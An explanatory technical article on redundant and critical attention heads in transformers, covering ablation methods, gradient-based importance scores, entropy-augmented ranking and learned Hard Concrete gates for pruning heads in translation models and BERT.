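# Redundant and critical attention heads in trained transformers

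## What an attention head is and how one is removed

A transformer is a type of neural network for processing text, and nearly all current language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design as a translation system. The transformer's central operation is attention, in which the network uses its representations of other words to update its representation of one word. Each layer performs attention several times in parallel, in units called attention heads. A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads.

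Trained models depend on some heads far more than on others. A head is redundant if removing it causes no notable loss in performance on a stated test, given the rest of the model. It is critical if removing it, alone or with a few others, seriously harms performance. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that most heads in two well-known models could be removed one at a time with little loss in performance. Papers define "removal" and "loss" differently, so whether a head counts as redundant or critical can depend on the definitions used.

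### The computation inside one head

The model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each position, and this running sum is called the residual stream. We write $x_t$ for the vector at position $t$ as it enters an attention layer.

A head has three learned matrices, and multiplying $x_t$ by each gives three shorter vectors: a query $q_t = W_Q x_t$, a key $k_t = W_K x_t$ and a value $v_t = W_V x_t$. To score how relevant position $j$ is to position $t$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $t$ and the key at $j$ (multiply matching entries, then add) and divides by the square root of the vectors' length, $d_h$. The division keeps the scores from growing with that length. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each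 one and dividing by the total. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_i \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_j \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j$$

A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. Queries and keys determine which positions the head takes information from, and values determine what information it takes. Because the weights always sum to one, a head cannot give every position zero weight. It can contribute little only if the values it averages are small or cancel out.

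### A layer as a sum of heads

The base model of Vaswani and colleagues has eight heads per layer, each with an output of 64 numbers, in a residual stream 512 numbers wide. Their paper describes the layer's output as a stack: lay the head outputs end to end, then multiply by one large output matrix $W_O$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that one can cut this matrix into a block for each head, and that the product is then a plain sum:

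$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} o_t^{(1)} \\ \vdots \\ o_t^{(H)} \end{bmatrix} = W_O^{(1)} o_t^{(1)} + \dots + W_O^{(H)} o_t^{(H)}$$

The two forms are mathematically identical. Programmers prefer the stack because one big multiplication runs faster, but the sum shows that heads in the same layer work independently and each add their own term to the residual stream.

Suppose a toy model has a residual stream two numbers wide and two heads of width one, and it processes a text of two tokens. At the second position, head A's query is 1.1 and the keys are 1 and 0, so its scores are 1.1 and 0. Exponentiating these gives about 3 and 1, which normalize to weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the values are 4 and 0, head A outputs 3. Head B gives both tokens equal scores, so it averages its values of 2 and 6 and outputs 4. If head A's block of the output matrix is (1, 2) and head B's is (0.5, −1), head A adds (3,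 6) to the stream and head B adds (2, −4). A stream that held (1, 1) before the layer then holds (6, 3) after it. With head B removed, it holds (4, 7), because head A still adds (3, 6).

Michel and colleagues write the deletion as a mask variable $\xi_h$ that multiplies each head's term:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \xi_h\, W_O^{(h)} o_t^{(h)}, \qquad \xi_h \in \{0, 1\}$$

Setting $\xi_h$ to 0 removes head $h$, and setting every mask to 1 restores the original layer. Values in between weaken a head without removing it. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) scale heads this way at every position in the text, so that a head's influence cannot return through an earlier token.

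Removing a head doesn't affect the other heads in its layer, but it changes the residual stream that later layers read. Those layers then produce different outputs, which sometimes offset part of the damage (self-repair). The resulting change in the model's answer therefore combines the direct effect of removing the head with the effects of these later changes.

### What to put in the head's place

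Ablation means switching off a component. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zeros, as the mask does. Mean ablation replaces the output with the head's average output over a collection of texts. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output from running the model on a different text.

Suppose that head B in the toy model gives nearly the same output whatever the text, averaging 3.5, and that on some other text it outputs 3. The replacements then have quite different effects:

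| Treatment of head B | Its output | Stream after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 | (6, 3) |
| Zero ablation | 0 | (4, 7) |
| Mean ablation | 3.5 | (5.75, 3.5) |
| Resample ablation | 3 | (5.5, 4) |

Head B carries hardly any information about the text, but zeroing it changes the residual stream a lot, because this removes a constant that later layers depend on. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes roughly similar heads in a small model trained on number sequences. Replacing the outputs of the first-layer heads with their averages over 1,000 samples raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

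Nothing in training makes zero a neutral value for a head's output, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. The main objection to zeroing, according to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), is that the later layers have probably never processed a stream without the head's usual contribution, unless training dropped layers at random. Zeroing also changes the stream's overall size, which matters because transformers rescale the stream before reading it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that zeroing one last-layer head in the small language model Pythia-160M could raise the score of the correct next token even where the head had been increasing that score, and that the rescaling alone produced this gain.

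Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two sources of damage from replacing a head's output. Deletion is the loss of the information the head carried about this particular text. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which can make the model process the text as if it were a different one, or as something unlike any text in its training. To isolate deletion, they search for the constant output that hurts the model's performance least. Any replacement chosen without regard to the text is a random draw among constants. On average it can do no better than the best constant, so any extra damage must come from spoofing.

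They tested this on GPT-2-small, using sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. For the median component (they tested both heads and feed-forward blocks), the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. So on this one narrow task, most of the damage from zeroing was spoofing. Resampling did worse than mean ablation, even though every replacement is an output the head really produces.

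Given these results, a small drop in performance after zeroing a head is good evidence that the head is redundant on that measure, because replacing its output with the best constant would reduce performance even less. A large drop is much weaker evidence that the head was carrying information.

Some researchers still zero heads. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does so because it studies what happens when a group of heads is completely off, and because the workable versions of mean ablation barely distinguished one group from another. Zeroing also suits someone who wants a smaller model, since a deleted head has no output. Mean and resample ablation also have a limitation. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), they delete only the information that varies across the chosen texts and preserve whatever is constant. If every text has the same grammatical form,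 a head that tracks grammar can appear to do nothing.

### Three kinds of transformer

The original translation model has an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which generates the translation one token at a time. It uses three kinds of attention. In encoder self-attention, source tokens attend to one another. In decoder self-attention, each position in the translation attends to itself and earlier positions, and a mask blocks later ones. Encoder-decoder attention takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder, which lets the decoder use information from the source sentence. The version that Michel and colleagues studied has six layers of each kind with 16 heads per layer, or 288 heads in total.

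BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) keeps only the encoder, and every token can attend to the words on both sides of it. The model first learns to fill in hidden words, then goes through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a particular task such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its base version has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

Generative language models such as the GPT series keep only the decoder and have no separate source text to attend to. They predict the next token from the tokens so far, append it, and repeat. They store old keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. With $H$ heads and a text of $T$ tokens, each layer stores $2THd_h$ numbers, and reading them back becomes a bottleneck on long texts.

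*GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) proposed grouped-query attention as a remedy. Each head keeps its own query, but the heads form $G$ groups and each group shares one set of keys and values, which shrinks the cache to $2TGd_h$. In tests on the translation and summarization model T5-XXL, eight groups cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score fell from 47.2 to 47.1. *PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) reports that most models with downloadable weights now use the scheme. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer, so four query heads share each set.

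When four query heads share keys and values, deleting one removes only its query matrix and its block of the output matrix. The other three still use the shared keys and values, so the key-value cache shrinks only when the whole group is removed. One could delete 24 of the 32 query heads in a Llama layer, leaving one per group, without shrinking the cache. *Prune, Update and Trim (2026)* avoids the problem by removing a key-value head together with all its query heads, though this makes the choice of what to remove coarser.

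The savings can be small even without sharing. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) report in *Magnitude Profile Pruning* that cutting half the heads reduces parameters by about 8% in grouped-query models and up to 16% in others. Zeroing the heads without removing them had an effect on running time that ranged from a small slowdown to a 3.5% speedup, because standard software still computes them.

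### Choices that change the answer

After removing heads, an experimenter can freeze the remaining weights (test-time pruning) or train them further (pruning with retraining). Freezing the weights shows how much the existing model depends on a head, while retraining shows whether a model could learn to do without it, which is a much easier condition to meet. The conversion experiments of Ainslie and colleagues suggest how large the difference can be, although they merged key and value heads instead of deleting whole heads. T5-XXL was of little use immediately after its key and value heads were merged into a single shared set, but additional training equal to about 5% of the original amount brought it close to its old quality.

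Removing several heads together can do more harm than removing each one alone would suggest. If two heads copy the same name into the answer, removing both may badly hurt performance even if removing either one does not. So even when every head on a long list is redundant on its own, it may not be safe to remove them all. Testing every combination is infeasible, because the 96 encoder self-attention heads of the translation model alone have about $8 \times 10^{28}$ subsets. Researchers instead rank heads by an importance score or build up a set step by step. Kadir and colleagues do the latter in one of their searches, each time adding the head whose removal does the most further damage with the earlier picks already removed.

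Most pruning permanently removes a fixed set of heads. *Grouped Query Experts (2026)* surveys other designs, which select heads separately for each token. Even if a model needs only half its heads for any one token, the same half may not be enough for every text. Go and Park found that head activity shifts even within a single exchange. They scored each head by its strongest attention to any single position in the prompt. The ranking of heads at the prompt's last token had an average correlation of only 0.58 with the ranking over the whole answer. The correlation rose to 0.77 when they used the ranking one token later, at the start of the answer. Their score measures attention, but a head can attend strongly to one position without the output depending on that head.

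Studies also differ in how they measure the loss of performance. Translation studies mostly report BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with reference translations. Studies of BERT tend to use accuracy, and studies of generative models often use perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes, so it can miss a steady loss of confidence that perplexity would register. Li and Janson raise another option, which is to compare the damaged model's predictions with the intact model's instead of with the correct answers. This also counts changes that are improvements.

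Two methods of choosing which heads to remove can score similarly on one measure and very differently on another. Dewage and colleagues removed half the heads of RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, with its weights frozen. The two methods they compared gave similar perplexities, 45.8 and 42.2. On fine-tuned versions of the model, the second method kept a score of 81.4 out of 100 at recognizing paraphrases, while the first method's score collapsed.

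## Removing heads from a trained model and ranking them by gradient

Michel and colleagues zeroed the outputs of chosen heads in two trained models, keeping all the weights frozen, and scored each model again. The first model was a large English-to-French version of the original transformer translation model, which scored 36.05 BLEU on a set of news articles before any heads were removed. The second was BERT-base, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the model judges whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither.

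### One head at a time

When each of the translation model's 96 encoder self-attention heads was removed in turn, only eight removals changed BLEU by a statistically significant amount, and four of those raised it. The most harmful removal lowered BLEU by 0.53, and the most helpful raised it by 0.24. In the second encoder layer, no single removal lowered the score. Training minimizes the error in predicting the next word rather than maximizing BLEU, so it doesn't guarantee that every head helps BLEU. Most of BERT's heads could also be removed one at a time with little change in accuracy.

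A change that isn't statistically significant isn't necessarily zero. A real loss of 0.1 BLEU could easily go undetected on one test set, and although a loss that small is trivial for one head, it could add up over dozens of heads. Conversely, with a threshold of 1%, about one head in 96 would show a significant change by chance even if none of them mattered.

The results might also have been specific to the test set. Michel and colleagues therefore repeated the removals on Reddit comments for the translation model and on sentence pairs from other kinds of text for BERT. For both models, the change in score from removing a head on one test set correlated at above 0.5 with the change on the other, and the heads that mattered most on one tended to matter on the other. They call these heads "universally" important, which is too strong, because a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter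 of the variation and each model was doing the same task on both test sets.

### One head per layer

Next they cut a single layer down to one head, left every other layer whole, and reported the score for whichever head did best. The changes in BLEU for the translation model were:

| Type of attention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | −1.31 | −0.16 | +0.12 | −0.15 | +0.02 | −0.36 |
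| Decoder self-attention | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.18 | +0.17 | −0.04 | +0.24 |
| Encoder-decoder attention | +0.24 | +0.06 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −1.55 | −13.56 |

Most layers did about as well with one head as with sixteen. The main exception was the last encoder-decoder layer, where keeping only one head lowered the model's score by more than a third. In BERT, the largest drop was 0.96 percentage points, in layer 9, and no layer's drop was statistically significant.

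These figures slightly understate the loss, because the best head in each layer was chosen on the same test used to score the model. When Michel and colleagues chose the head on one set of news articles and tested the model on another, the loss grew to 18.89 BLEU in the last encoder-decoder layer and 2.75 in the layer before it. The loss was 1.96 in the first encoder layer and still less than 0.7 in every other layer.

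The effects of removing heads one at a time are a poor guide to the effect of removing them together. In the second encoder layer, the individual changes for fifteen of the heads add up to a gain of about one BLEU point, but removing fifteen together lowered the score by 0.16 in the best case.

### A gradient score for each head

To remove heads from the whole model at once, one needs an order in which to remove them. Ablating each head separately takes one run through the data per head, which means 144 runs for BERT and 288 for the translation model. Michel and colleagues looked for something cheaper. What they wanted to know was how much the loss $\mathcal{L}(x)$, the model's error on a text $x$, changes when the mask $\xi_h$ goes from 1 to 0. They estimated this from the slope of the loss at $\xi_h = 1$, as if the loss followed a straight line all the way down to 0:

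$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}}(x) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{on}}(x)\right| \approx \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = I_h$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over texts, the subscripts show whether head $h$ is off or on, and $I_h$ is the head's importance score. The slope is easy to compute. Write $a_t^{(h)} = W_O^{(h)} o_t^{(h)}$ for the vector that head $h$ adds to the residual stream at position $t$. The mask multiplies this vector at every position, so by the chain rule

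$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\sum_t a_t^{(h)} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial a_t^{(h)}}\right|$$

The second factor is a gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each number in the vector changes. Training computes gradients in a backward pass through the network. All heads in a layer add to the same stream, so they share the same gradient at each position. One forward pass and one backward pass per text are enough to score every head in the model.

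In the toy model, head B adds (2, −4) at the second position, and this example ignores the first. If the gradient there is (0.03, −0.01) on one text, the dot product is 0.06 + 0.04 = +0.1, so the loss is about 0.1 higher with the head than without it. If the head adds the same vector on another text but the gradient is (−0.03, 0.01), the product is −0.1, so the head lowers the loss by about 0.1. The plain average of the two products is zero, which would rank head B first for removal even though both predictions depend on it. The average of their absolute values is 0.1. Michel and colleagues found taking absolute values to be crucial for this reason.

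The drawback is that the score no longer distinguishes helpful heads from harmful ones. A head that raises the loss by 0.1 on every text also scores 0.1, so pruning by this ranking keeps some heads whose removal would improve the model.

They also rescaled the scores within each layer, dividing them by the square root of the sum of their squares. In a layer with two heads, scores of 3 and 4 become 0.6 and 0.8, and so do scores of 0.03 and 0.04 in another two-head layer. The rescaled score shows how a head compares with the other heads in its layer, but not how much the layer matters.

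The straight line is the weakest part of the method, because a slope describes a slight weakening of a head and removal is a large change. Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, derive a limit on how much the average loss can rise when a set $R$ of heads goes:

$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \le \sum_{h \in R} I_h + \frac{\beta}{2} \sum_{h \in R} \mathbb{E}_x \lVert o^{(h)} \rVert^2$$

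The first term is the sum of the gradient scores, before any rescaling by layer. In the second, $\beta$ measures how sharply the loss curves, and $\lVert o^{(h)} \rVert^2$ is the squared size of the head's output. Choi and colleagues expect the first term to dominate in normal conditions, but under this limit, removing a head with a small score and a large output could still do real damage. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* that a small gradient does not guarantee redundancy, so they mask each head and measure the loss directly instead of approximating it.

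### Removing heads in bulk

Michel and colleagues ranked all heads by this score and removed the lowest-scoring first, a tenth of the total at each step, without retraining. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads, and BERT about 40% on MultiNLI, before performance dropped noticeably. That is about 58 heads in each model. Removing more made scores on both tasks fall sharply. When fine-tuned for other tasks, BERT could lose up to 60% of its heads on SST-2 (classifying sentences as positive or negative), and 50% on judging grammaticality and on recognizing paraphrases.

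They also tried ranking heads by the measured change in BLEU or accuracy from removing each one alone. The gradient score worked better, although it is only an approximation. One likely reason is that the loss, unlike accuracy, reflects small changes in the model's confidence.

"No noticeable loss" was judged from a curve with steps of 10%, and a later repeat found larger losses. Choi and colleagues applied the gradient score to other fine-tuned copies of BERT-base, also with frozen weights. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell from 84.57% to 82.25% with 30% of the heads removed, and to 78.67% with half removed. On SST-2, it fell from 92.43% to 87.27% with half removed, whereas the original curve had shown no noticeable loss even at 60%. They used only 32 examples, which may have made the ranking noisier. Even so, it would be unwise to assume the 2019 percentages hold for BERT in general.

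In the translation model, the effect of pruning also depended on the type of attention. Michel and colleagues pruned only one of the three types at a time. With 20% of the heads left in either the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention, the model still produced reasonable translations, at around 30 BLEU. Removing more than 60% of the encoder-decoder heads ruined the output. This fits the collapse in performance when the last encoder-decoder layer had only one head. The decoder has access to the source sentence only through encoder-decoder attention, so it is hard for the rest of the model to compensate for damage there.

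Later papers sometimes give much larger numbers for BERT. In their survey *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (January 2026), Kadem and Zheng write that the 2019 experiments showed that 70–90% of BERT's heads could be removed with minimal loss, and they repeat the range in their conclusion. This misreports the results, which were 40% on MultiNLI and 50–60% on the other tasks. Michel and colleagues also warn in their introduction that "the majority of heads must remain to avoid catastrophic drops in performance".

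The mistake may come from confusing heads that can be removed individually with heads that can all be removed together. In the translation model, 88 of the 96 encoder heads (92%) could each be removed alone without a significant difference, but only about a fifth of the heads in the whole model could be removed together without noticeable harm. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) reports a figure near 70% for a different model, OPT-66B, a generative model with 66 billion parameters whose average accuracy changed little until about that share of its heads was removed.

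### What removal saves

Attention accounts for roughly a third of the parameters in both 2019 models, so deleting 40% of BERT's heads shrinks it by only about 13%. An early version of the paper reported that BERT with half its heads deleted ran 81% faster on single examples but hardly any faster in batches of 32. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face tried to reproduce the results, which led Michel and colleagues to find a bug in their speed test. The corrected version reports a speed gain of 17.5% at large batch sizes and about 2% on single examples.

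That gain requires really deleting the heads' matrices, because zeroing alone, as Dewage and colleagues found, hardly changes the speed.

### When heads become unequal

To find out when the differences between heads arise during training, Michel and colleagues trained a smaller German-to-English model, with six layers and eight heads per layer, and repeated the bulk removal after every epoch (one pass through the training data). In the first two epochs, the BLEU score fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so removing 10% of the heads lowered the model's score at that stage by about 10%. Differences between heads began to appear as early as epoch 3. From epoch 10 onwards, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the score.

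They conclude that heads start out about equally important and that training determines early, though not immediately, which ones will matter. The first conclusion is less secure than the second. The steady decline could also mean that the gradient score ranks heads badly at the start of training, since removing heads in a poor order is much like removing them at random. Comparing the ranked order with a random one at each epoch would distinguish the two explanations.

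The experiment doesn't show that one could have trained the model with fewer heads from the start. In a later article on the work, Michel writes that sixteen heads are better than one during training, even if many of them are redundant afterwards.

### Attention attribution

The gradient score uses the slope at a single point, with the head fully on, so it can underestimate heads whose effect levels off. Suppose that increasing a layer's attention weights from zero to half their normal size raises the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.9, and that increasing them from half to full size adds only 0.01. The slope near full size is tiny, so the heads look unimportant, although they account for a gain of 0.41.

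Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, dealt with this by averaging the slope over the whole path from zero to full size. If $A$ holds the attention weights of all heads in a layer, $A_h$ those of head $h$, and $F$ is the model's probability for the correct answer, then

$$\text{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(sA)}{\partial A_h}\, ds$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, so the result has one value for each pair of tokens. The sum of these values over all pairs and all heads in the layer equals the total change in $F$ between zero and full attention. Hao and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps. To measure a head's importance, they took its largest value on each of 200 held-out examples and averaged these maxima. A weakness of this method is that the path includes attention weights that sum to less than one, which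 softmax never produces.

Hao and colleagues' method was little better than the gradient score for choosing which heads to prune. With only 10% of BERT's heads left, accuracy on MultiNLI was about 60% with their method and about 40% with the gradient score. Guessing among the three answers gives about 33%, so neither model was still of much use. Elsewhere, they describe their method only as competitive.

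They also found that BERT's heads gave large attention weights to the separator token that marks the end of a sentence, but those connections contributed little to the prediction, so a large attention weight does not show that a connection is important. They compared heads across tasks, which the 2019 experiments had not done, and found that the important heads were roughly the same for three tasks that involve comparing two sentences but different for judging sentiment. A head that seems redundant on one task may therefore be needed for another.

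### Adding attention entropy

Choi and colleagues began with the sharp drop in accuracy that occurs when gradient-based pruning continues after the safely removable heads are gone. In a film-review sentence that the pruned BERT misclassified, they found that some heads removed during the drop had attended strongly to the words carrying the sentiment, while some surviving heads attended to uninformative tokens. The gradient score depends on a head's output, not on how the head distributes its attention, so a sharply focused head and a diffuse one can receive the same score.

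Their remedy uses entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. If the weights are $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. Spreading attention evenly over four tokens gives 1.39, and putting 97% of it on one of them and 1% on each of the others gives 0.17. The combined score, HIES (Head Importance-Entropy Score), is

$$\text{HIES}_h = \lambda \hat{I}_h + (1-\lambda)(1-\hat{S}_h)$$

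where $\hat{I}_h$ is the gradient score and $\hat{S}_h$ the entropy, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a focused head with a gradient score of 0.2 and an entropy of 0.1 gets 0.55. A diffuse head with a gradient score of 0.4 and an entropy of 0.9 gets 0.25 and goes first, although the gradient alone would have kept it longer.

Averaged over eight language tasks, with BERT's weights frozen and a score of 86.80 before any removal, the results were:

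| Heads removed | At random | By gradient score | By HIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.67 | 86.42 | 86.50 |
| 30% | 79.59 | 84.47 | 85.20 |
| 50% | 69.82 | 79.50 | 81.43 |

Removing a tenth of BERT's heads in any order, even at random, lowers its score by about one point, so a good ranking starts to matter only when more heads are removed. With 50% removed, ranking heads by gradient gives a score nearly ten points higher than random removal, while ranking them by entropy gives one about two points higher.

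That two-point average gain is uneven across tasks. On judging grammaticality, HIES raised the score from 59.48 to 68.52, which accounts for more than half of the average gain, while on four of the eight tasks the difference was under 0.3 points either way. Choi and colleagues also tuned $\lambda$ separately for each task and each level of pruning. A value close to 1 reproduces the gradient ranking, so the combined score was unlikely to do much worse than that ranking. The evidence that entropy itself helps is therefore modest. The finding about the separator token is also a reason for caution, because a head can focus its attention on a token that contributes nothing.

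The sharp fall may also happen because a ranking computed on the intact model no longer holds once dozens of heads are missing. Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, found that removing one head from BERT also changed the gradients in other layers. They therefore recompute all scores after every removal, which for BERT means going through the scoring data up to 144 times instead of once. Unlike the 2019 score, theirs multiplies the sizes of the gradients for the head's query, key and value matrices.

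With about 20% of its heads left, BERT still classified the sentiment of financial texts with 90.08% accuracy, down from 96.82%, which means it made about three times as many errors. RoBERTa needed about 70% of its heads to stay near its original score on a different task, judging the sentiment of tweets. Guo and Sheridan's method beat both random removal and a ranking by entropy, but they did not compare it with the 2019 gradient score. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from recomputing the scores and how much from the new formula.

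## Learning which heads to keep

The gradient score measures each head's effect in the intact model, so the ranking goes out of date as heads are removed. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, instead learned the whole set of heads to keep at once. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that gradient descent adjusts in the same way as the model's weights. A value of 0 removes the head, as with the mask variable of Michel and colleagues. Each gate has the same value for every sentence, so the result is a fixed, smaller model.

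If the gates were trained only to reduce translation error, nothing would push the gate of a useless but harmless head to close. The training objective therefore needs a second term that penalizes every head in use.

### Why gradient descent cannot minimize a count

The simplest penalty is the number of nonzero gates, called the $L_0$ norm, but gradient descent can't minimize it directly. Gradient descent uses the slope of the objective to decide which way to adjust each gate. Lowering a gate from 0.8 to 0.7 doesn't change the count, and the same is true of any change between nonzero values, so the penalty's slope is zero there. The count changes only when a gate reaches exactly 0, where it drops by one all at once.

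The sum of the gates does have a slope, but it penalizes the size of a gate rather than the presence of a head. If the model's weights are still trainable, training could shrink a gate to 0.1 and make the head's output matrix ten times larger. The head's output would be exactly the same, with a tenth of the penalty.

Voita and colleagues took their solution from *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017), which used it to remove neurons from image classifiers. Each gate becomes a random number, drawn afresh during training from a distribution with an adjustable setting. The number of non-zero gates still jumps from one draw to the next, but the probability that a gate is non-zero changes smoothly with its setting. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of active heads, which gradient descent can reduce.

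### The Hard Concrete gate

Louizos and colleagues call their distribution Hard Concrete. Each gate has one learned number, $\log \alpha$, and a higher value makes the gate more likely to be open. Drawing a gate value $g$ takes three steps:

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log \alpha}{\beta}\right), \qquad \bar{s} = s(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma, \qquad g = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s}))$$

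The first step draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, shifts it according to $\log \alpha$, and maps the result to a value $s$ between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly $s$ clusters near the two ends. But $s$ never reaches 0 or 1, and a head with a gate of 0.001 has not been removed. The second step therefore stretches the range to run from $\gamma$, slightly below 0, to $\zeta$, slightly above 1. The third step sets values below 0 to exactly 0 and values above 1 to 1.

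Louizos and colleagues use $\gamma = -0.1$, $\zeta = 1.1$ and $\beta = 2/3$. With these constants, a gate is non-zero when $s$ exceeds $1/12$, and the probability of that is

$$P(g \neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(\log \alpha - \beta \log \frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right) \approx \sigma(\log \alpha + 1.60)$$

Here are two gates with different settings and the same random draw:

| | $\log \alpha = 2$ | $\log \alpha = -3$ |
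|---|---|---|
| Random draw $u$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the sigmoid, $s$ | 0.953 | 0.011 |
| After stretching, $\bar{s}$ | 1.043 | −0.087 |
| After clipping, $g$ | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of being non-zero | 0.97 | 0.20 |

Other draws give intermediate values. With $u = 0.3$ the gate on the left is 0.92, and with $u = 0.95$ the gate on the right is 0.475. Learning requires these intermediate values because a small change in $\log \alpha$ doesn't change a clipped gate, so the translation error can influence $\log \alpha$ only through draws that leave the gate unclipped.

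The full objective of Voita and colleagues adds the price to the ordinary translation loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h P(g_h \neq 0)$$

The number $\lambda$ is the penalty for keeping one head. Roughly, a head survives if closing its gate would raise the translation loss by more than $\lambda$, given the current state of the other gates. Accounting for the other gates is the main advantage over ranking heads in the intact model. When two heads do the same job, closing one gate increases the loss that would result from removing the other head, so the other head stays.

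Almost every gate ended up nearly certain to be open or nearly certain to be closed, although nothing in the objective explicitly rewards fully open gates. Voita and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which discourages the network from relying on middle values. After training, they set each gate to 0 or 1, which left an ordinary transformer with fewer heads.

### Translation with a fraction of the heads

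They tested the method on English-to-Russian models with six layers and eight heads per layer, or 48 heads for each of the three types of attention. They trained one model on 2.5 million sentence pairs from WMT, an annual translation competition, and another on 6 million pairs of film subtitles (OpenSubtitles). They added the gates after both models were fully trained, then varied $\lambda$ to get models with different numbers of heads.

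When only the encoder had gates, 10 of its 48 heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full WMT model. On the subtitles, 4 of 48 were enough to keep the loss to 0.25 BLEU. With only four heads across six layers, at least two layers had no attention left and added only their feed-forward block's output to the residual stream.

These figures do not measure test-time pruning, because Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while the gates closed. They froze the decoder so that it couldn't take over the work of the missing heads, but the surviving encoder heads had time to adapt. Some that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. The result shows that an encoder can learn to work with 10 heads, not that the original encoder was using only 10.

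They then put gates on all three types of attention. For each pruned model, they also trained another from random weights with the same number of heads in every layer:

| Data | Encoder self-attention heads | Decoder self-attention heads | Encoder-decoder heads | BLEU, pruned | BLEU, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 48 | 48 | 48 | 29.6 (full model) | |
| WMT | 14 | 31 | 30 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
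| WMT | 12 | 21 | 25 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| WMT | 8 | 13 | 15 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| WMT | 5 | 9 | 12 | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| OpenSubtitles | 48 | 48 | 48 | 32.4 (full model) | |
| OpenSubtitles | 27 | 31 | 46 | 32.24 | 32.23 |
| OpenSubtitles | 13 | 17 | 31 | 32.23 | 31.98 |
| OpenSubtitles | 6 | 9 | 13 | 32.27 | 31.84 |

The WMT model could lose about half its heads with no drop in BLEU. Removing 86 of its 144 heads lowered BLEU by 0.24, and keeping only 26 lowered it by 0.7. The subtitle model could be cut to 28 heads with almost no loss, perhaps because its sentences are much shorter, averaging 8 tokens compared with 24 for WMT.

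Every model trained from scratch did worse than its pruned counterpart, by up to half a BLEU point. Voita and colleagues infer that heads are less likely to learn important roles when there are few of them from the start. The pruned models also had the advantage of starting as fully trained models. In preliminary experiments, training with the gates from the beginning scored 0.2–0.6 BLEU lower than adding them afterwards, which suggests that the benefit comes from starting with a trained full-size model.

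Still, half a point is a small difference. The WMT model trained from scratch with 26 heads came within 1.2 BLEU of one with 144. In *Losing Heads in the Lottery*, Behnke and Heafield (2020) found similarly small differences for English-to-German when they varied the number of heads per layer while keeping head size fixed. Models with 16, 8, 4 and 2 heads per layer averaged 30.1, 30.4, 29.8 and 29.5 BLEU. Extra heads seem to help training slightly, but a model can learn most of the task without them.

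### Which types of attention lose heads first

Pruning removed encoder self-attention heads first and encoder-decoder attention heads last, which is consistent with Michel and colleagues' finding that removing heads from the last encoder-decoder layer hurt performance. Decoder self-attention was in between. It was almost as resistant to pruning as encoder-decoder attention on WMT, but only slightly more resistant than encoder self-attention on the subtitles.

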